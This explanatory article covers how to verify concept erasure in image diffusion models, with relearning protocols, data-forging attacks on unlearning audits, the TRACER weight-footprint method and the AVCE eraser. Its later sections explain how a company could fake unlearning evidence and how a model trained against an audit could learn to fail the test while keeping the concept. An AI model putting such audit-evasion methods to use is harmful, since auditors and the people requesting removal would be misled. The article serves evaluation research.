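A relearning test has to compare speeds. Let $n$ be the number of fine-tuning steps on church pictures before the model draws churches at some fixed rate. The share of the work that the edited model saves is

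$$S=1-\frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{never saw a church}}}$$

If $S$ is near 0, the edited model learns churches as though for the first time. If it is near 1, almost everything it needed was still in the weights. Both models need the same architecture and fine-tuning recipe, because the recipe affects the score. In Ren and colleagues' results, one term in the training loss, which keeps the model's response to ordinary captions unchanged, raised the style score from 0.14 to 0.29. Such tuning may also explain why their add-on scored lower on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art, than on a model trained on almost none.

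Damage can also distort $S$. A damaged network may learn everything slowly, which would make a hidden concept look removed. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that was never trained on images of churches and has been damaged to the same degree by gradient ascent on golf balls.

Another check is to fine-tune the edited model only on pictures of small white wooden churches. A model that had never been trained on churches should learn to draw those and not much else. If the edited model also starts drawing Gothic cathedrals, its weights still held that knowledge from earlier training, because the fine-tuning set contained no cathedrals.

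### A protocol for one concept

Suppose a laboratory wants to know what gradient ascent does to a model's concept of a church. It trains two small text-to-image models on the same captioned pictures of everyday objects, except that it leaves every church out of one model's training set. It runs ascent on churches in the ordinary model, and ascent on golf balls in a copy of each model. Before any testing, it fixes the prompts, samplers, number of images and stopping points, so that the results can't influence these choices.

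The table lists the results expected under each view. If ascent has no defined end point, a run that goes on too long produces the results in the last column.

| Test | Concept removed | Concept hidden | Ascent ran too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts for a church | As few churches as from the model that never saw one | Few churches | Few churches, and few recognisable objects of any kind |
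| Probes that leave the weights unchanged | Churches as rare as in the model that never saw one | At least one probe may bring churches back | Probes fail for parachutes too |
| Church probes on the model with ascent on golf balls | Succeed | Succeed | Fail |
| Likelihood of new church pictures with an empty caption | About the same as in the model that never saw one | Close to the original model's | Very low, and very low for other pictures too |
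| Fine-tuning on pictures without churches | No churches return | Churches return | Churches may return along with everything else |
| Fine-tuning on churches | As slow as in the model that never saw one | Much faster | Slow for every object |
| Same tests after 20, 40, 60 and 120 steps of ascent | Results settle | Results settle | Results keep changing |

The last row tests the third view most directly. If that view is right, the copy saved after 20 steps might seem only to hide the concept and the copy saved after 120 steps might seem damaged, with no natural stopping point between them.

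The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the comparison works. "Returned" is the share of images that show a church after fine-tuning only on other objects. The last row gives the number of steps of fine-tuning on church pictures needed for 45% of images to show a church.

| Illustrative result | Original | Ascent on churches | Ascent on golf balls | Never saw a church | Never saw a church, ascent on golf balls |
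|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches, plain prompt | 90% | 0% | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Parachutes, plain prompt | 90% | 62% | 61% | 90% | 60% |
| Churches, textual inversion | 88% | 3% | 57% | 12% | 8% |
| Parachutes, textual inversion | 88% | 58% | 57% | 87% | 56% |
| Churches returned | 90% | 35% | 85% | 2% | 2% |
| Steps to relearn churches | – | 100 | – | 400 | 500 |

Damage does not explain the result in this example. Textual inversion still finds parachutes in the church model, so $R$ is about 0.05, and it still finds churches in the equally damaged golf-ball model. On these results alone, the church model would pass as having lost the concept. It produces even fewer churches than the model trained without churches, so ascent overshot.

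After fine-tuning on other objects, however, churches return in 35% of the church model's images, while the models that never saw a church stay at 2%. The church model also relearns churches in 100 steps, compared with 500 for those models, which gives an $S$ of 0.8. The laboratory should conclude that ascent blocked the inputs that lead to churches but left most of the knowledge in the weights. If the church model had stayed at 2% and needed about 500 steps, removal would have been the better explanation. If textual inversion had found churches in only 5% of the golf-ball model's images, the church model's low rate in that test would not have been evidence of forgetting.

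Using small models keeps the compute for this protocol manageable, but the answer may not carry over to Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion has learned far more concepts that overlap with churches, so it has more from which a church could be reconstructed.

### Why the weights don't prove it

These controls need the weights, the training data and time on suitable hardware. A photographer who asks a company to make its model forget a picture usually has none of these. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that measures such as relearning time mean little without a retrained model for comparison, which the photographer doesn't have either.

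Would publishing the weights settle the matter? Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that it would not, because the same weights can come from different data. A training step moves the weights by the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose that batch $B$ contains the photograph, and that the company finds another batch $B'$ without it such that

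$$\left\|\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x)-\frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{x\in B'}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x)\right\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If the company can do this at every step that used the photograph, the finished model could plausibly have been trained with or without it, and the weights don't show which happened. A complete training log doesn't settle the question either, because a checker who recomputes each step has to tolerate small numerical differences, and a forged log may fall within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran.

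Later work disputes how easily anyone could exploit this. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. The errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful checker with the full log would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that data points able to stand in for a given one are rare. Under certain assumptions, their volume shrinks at least as fast as

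$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ counts the directions in which the gradient hardly changes. With $d-r=20$ and a tolerance of 0.01, this factor is $10^{-20}$. A forger searches for such points instead of waiting to meet one by chance, so rarity alone is no protection. Dixit and colleagues' answer is that the points would look so unlike ordinary data that statistical tests could pick them out.

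Zhang and colleagues found a way to evade the check without falsifying the log. The company retrains without the photograph but chooses each batch to imitate what the photograph would have contributed, for example by substituting the most similar picture of the same class. Every step in the log is genuine, so even a checker who allows no error will accept it. The method also passes tests in which people plant mislabelled examples and later ask the company to forget them. It exposes a weakness in the retraining standard itself, because a photograph can guide the training of a model that never trained on it.

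Cryptography can strengthen checks on the unlearning process. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known kinds of forgery. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead changes the definition of unlearning. It describes comparison with a retrained model as generally not auditable and replaces it with a statistical independence condition that an outsider can test on the model's outputs.

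An outsider could easily check whether a company ran gradient ascent, because a run of 60 steps on 500 pictures is short enough to repeat in full and compare with the published weights. But a match would prove only that the company ran ascent on those pictures. Thudi and colleagues require an unlearning claim to include both a procedure that ensures removal and evidence that the company followed it. Repeating the run can provide that evidence, but whether ascent ensures removal is disputed.

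### No clear standard for a concept

The retraining standard is clear for a single photograph, but for churches someone first has to decide which pictures count as churches. A wedding on church steps probably does, but it is less clear whether a distant village with a steeple does, or a chapel converted into a restaurant.

*Opt-In Art* illustrates how much such filtering decisions affect the training data. In a sample of the original collection, 3.15% of the pictures contained artwork. To remove them, Ren and colleagues discarded 4.7% of the collection because of words in the captions and 16.7% because of the pictures' similarity to terms such as "painting". Their threshold was strict enough to exclude even a photograph of a man painting. They therefore removed several times as many pictures as contained art, yet 0.71% of the remaining pictures still contained some. A looser threshold would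 have produced a different collection and a different "model without art". Anyone who claims that an edited model matches one that never saw a church should therefore specify the filter used to decide which pictures count as containing a church.

### Reading the erased concept from the weights

An outsider who has both the original and the edited weights can learn a lot about what the owner tried to erase. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TRACER, a method that identifies the erased concepts without generating any images.

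It starts from the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$. When a layer receives an input $x$, such as the encoding of the word "church", the edit changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$. The squared size of that change is

$$\|\Delta W x\|^2=x^\top\left(\Delta W^\top\Delta W\right)x$$

An edit aimed at churches should make this large for "church" and small for most other words. TRACER combines the matrices $\Delta W^\top\Delta W$ from layers that receive the same kind of input. It also reduces the weight of whatever the encodings of all the candidate words have in common, since otherwise some words would score highly against any edit. It then picks the word that explains the most change, then the word that explains the most of what is left, and repeats this until the best remaining candidate no longer stands out. The number of words chosen is its estimate of how many concepts the owner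 erased.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on twelve erasure methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one to twenty objects erased together. The standard list of candidates had 1,000 names. A result counted as correct only if TRACER found every erased object and named no others. TRACER was correct for every model in nearly all settings, and its lowest score was 94%, for ESD with five objects and for a pruning method with ten.

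Comparing images from the original and edited models was much less effective, even when the researchers supplied the true number of erased objects. With five objects erased, this comparison found 16.2% of them for ESD and 36.6% for UCE, while TRACER found them all. Edits also disturb neighbouring concepts, so worse images of barns can look like an attempt to erase barns.

The footprint shows which concept the owner targeted, but it doesn't show whether the concept is gone. TRACER identified UCE's targets perfectly, even though textual inversion brings back most UCE-erased objects. An outsider could use the footprint to check that a company edited the concept it promised to edit. But the footprint also exposes the removal request to anyone who can detect it, even if the person who made the request wanted it kept private, much as abnormally large errors reveal a deleted portrait. Retraining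 from scratch without the concept would not leave such a small, targeted difference.

Gradient ascent was not among the methods tested. There is reason to expect it to leave a footprint, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is an input to the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. If the captions mention churches, the changes to the text-processing matrices will point partly towards the encodings of those captions. But Adam-type optimisers rescale every weight separately, which makes the pattern less clear, and general damage adds changes unrelated to churches. Deng and colleagues left out models with erased faces because the edits had also degraded other content, which suggests that broad damage makes the test harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues' models could be used to test directly whether gradient ascent leaves a footprint.

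### Training a model to pass the audit

The other October 2026 paper, *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), builds an erasure method around a test of what the network still contains. Sharma and colleagues published the test in 2024. The original model draws a church, and the tester adds noise up to 60% of the way through the schedule. The edited model then removes the noise with an empty prompt. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, about 40% of the picture's amplitude survives, so the edited model gets more help than it does in Lu and colleagues' completion probe. After real erasure, the test's retrieval score should be near 1 and its confidence score, which comes from a classifier, should be near 0.

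The erasure method, AVCE, has three stages:

1. It searches for embeddings far from the concept's name that still evoke the concept, and combines them into a single "anchor".
2. It uses formulas to rewrite the cross-attention matrices at that anchor and to shrink the self-attention matrices along directions associated with the concept.
3. It fine-tunes both sets of matrices for 500 steps, with extra loss terms that check each set separately for traces of the concept.

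The main experiment erased ten objects at once, including churches and golf balls, from SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. In the table, P4D is an attack that searches for prompts.

| Measure | Original | ESD | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects drawn from plain prompts | 87.2% | 77.8% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
| Success of P4D | 98.2% | 92.2% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
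| Retrieval score (higher is better) | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Confidence score (lower is better) | – | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

AVCE is clearly the most effective eraser here, and it kept general image quality close to that of the other methods. The models edited with UCE and RECE drew none of the objects, but only because they had collapsed, so Deng and colleagues sensibly reported no audit scores for them. The table is poor evidence that the older methods hide concepts, because models edited with those methods still drew the objects from plain prompts in most images. The concepts were still in plain view, so the audit was almost certain to find them.

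The scores are hard to interpret. The appendix defines the retrieval score as the similarity between the edited model's output and the original picture of the concept, but that similarity should fall, not rise, when a concept disappears. The appendix also averages the results over six guidance scales, though the scale should make no difference with an empty prompt, because the two predictions in the guidance formula are then identical. The paper gives no scores for a model that never saw the concept, so it is unclear what score would indicate that the concept is absent.

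An audit may no longer measure forgetting once a model has been trained against it. Deng and colleagues say that they use the audit's signal in their erasure procedure and then use the same audit as their main evaluation. The training and the audit overlap only partly, because the fine-tuning losses mostly make the network respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt, and the audit never uses the name. The method also shrinks the self-attention matrices, which has an effect whatever the prompt. This shrinking is therefore the more likely reason for the better scores, and it is also the part of the method that most resembles removal.

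A network can still learn to fail a particular test without losing the concept. For example, it could learn to recognise a church at the noise levels the auditor uses and turn it into a barn, while keeping everything it knows about churches. STEREO, which trains against prompt searches, may be a milder example. In Lu and colleagues' study, it resisted textual inversion but finished far more half-made pictures than gradient ascent, which had not trained against any probe.

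Results on tests that played no part in training are therefore stronger evidence. AVCE's low attack rates provide some such evidence, but its search for anchors resembles the attacks, and most of its advantage over the other methods already appears with plain prompts. The AVCE researchers acknowledge that they relied on a single audit and did not test attacks designed around the anchor or recovery by fine-tuning. Even a relearning test wouldn't stay independent of training for long, since Gao and colleagues already train models to resist relearning.

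An auditor can make this kind of training less useful by choosing the noise levels, prompts and fine-tuning pictures only after the owner has submitted the model. Comparing the submitted model with one that was never trained on the concept would also help. If the comparison model turns 12% of the noised outlines into churches and the submitted model turns none of them into churches, the submitted model has learned something about the test beyond what a lack of knowledge about churches would explain.
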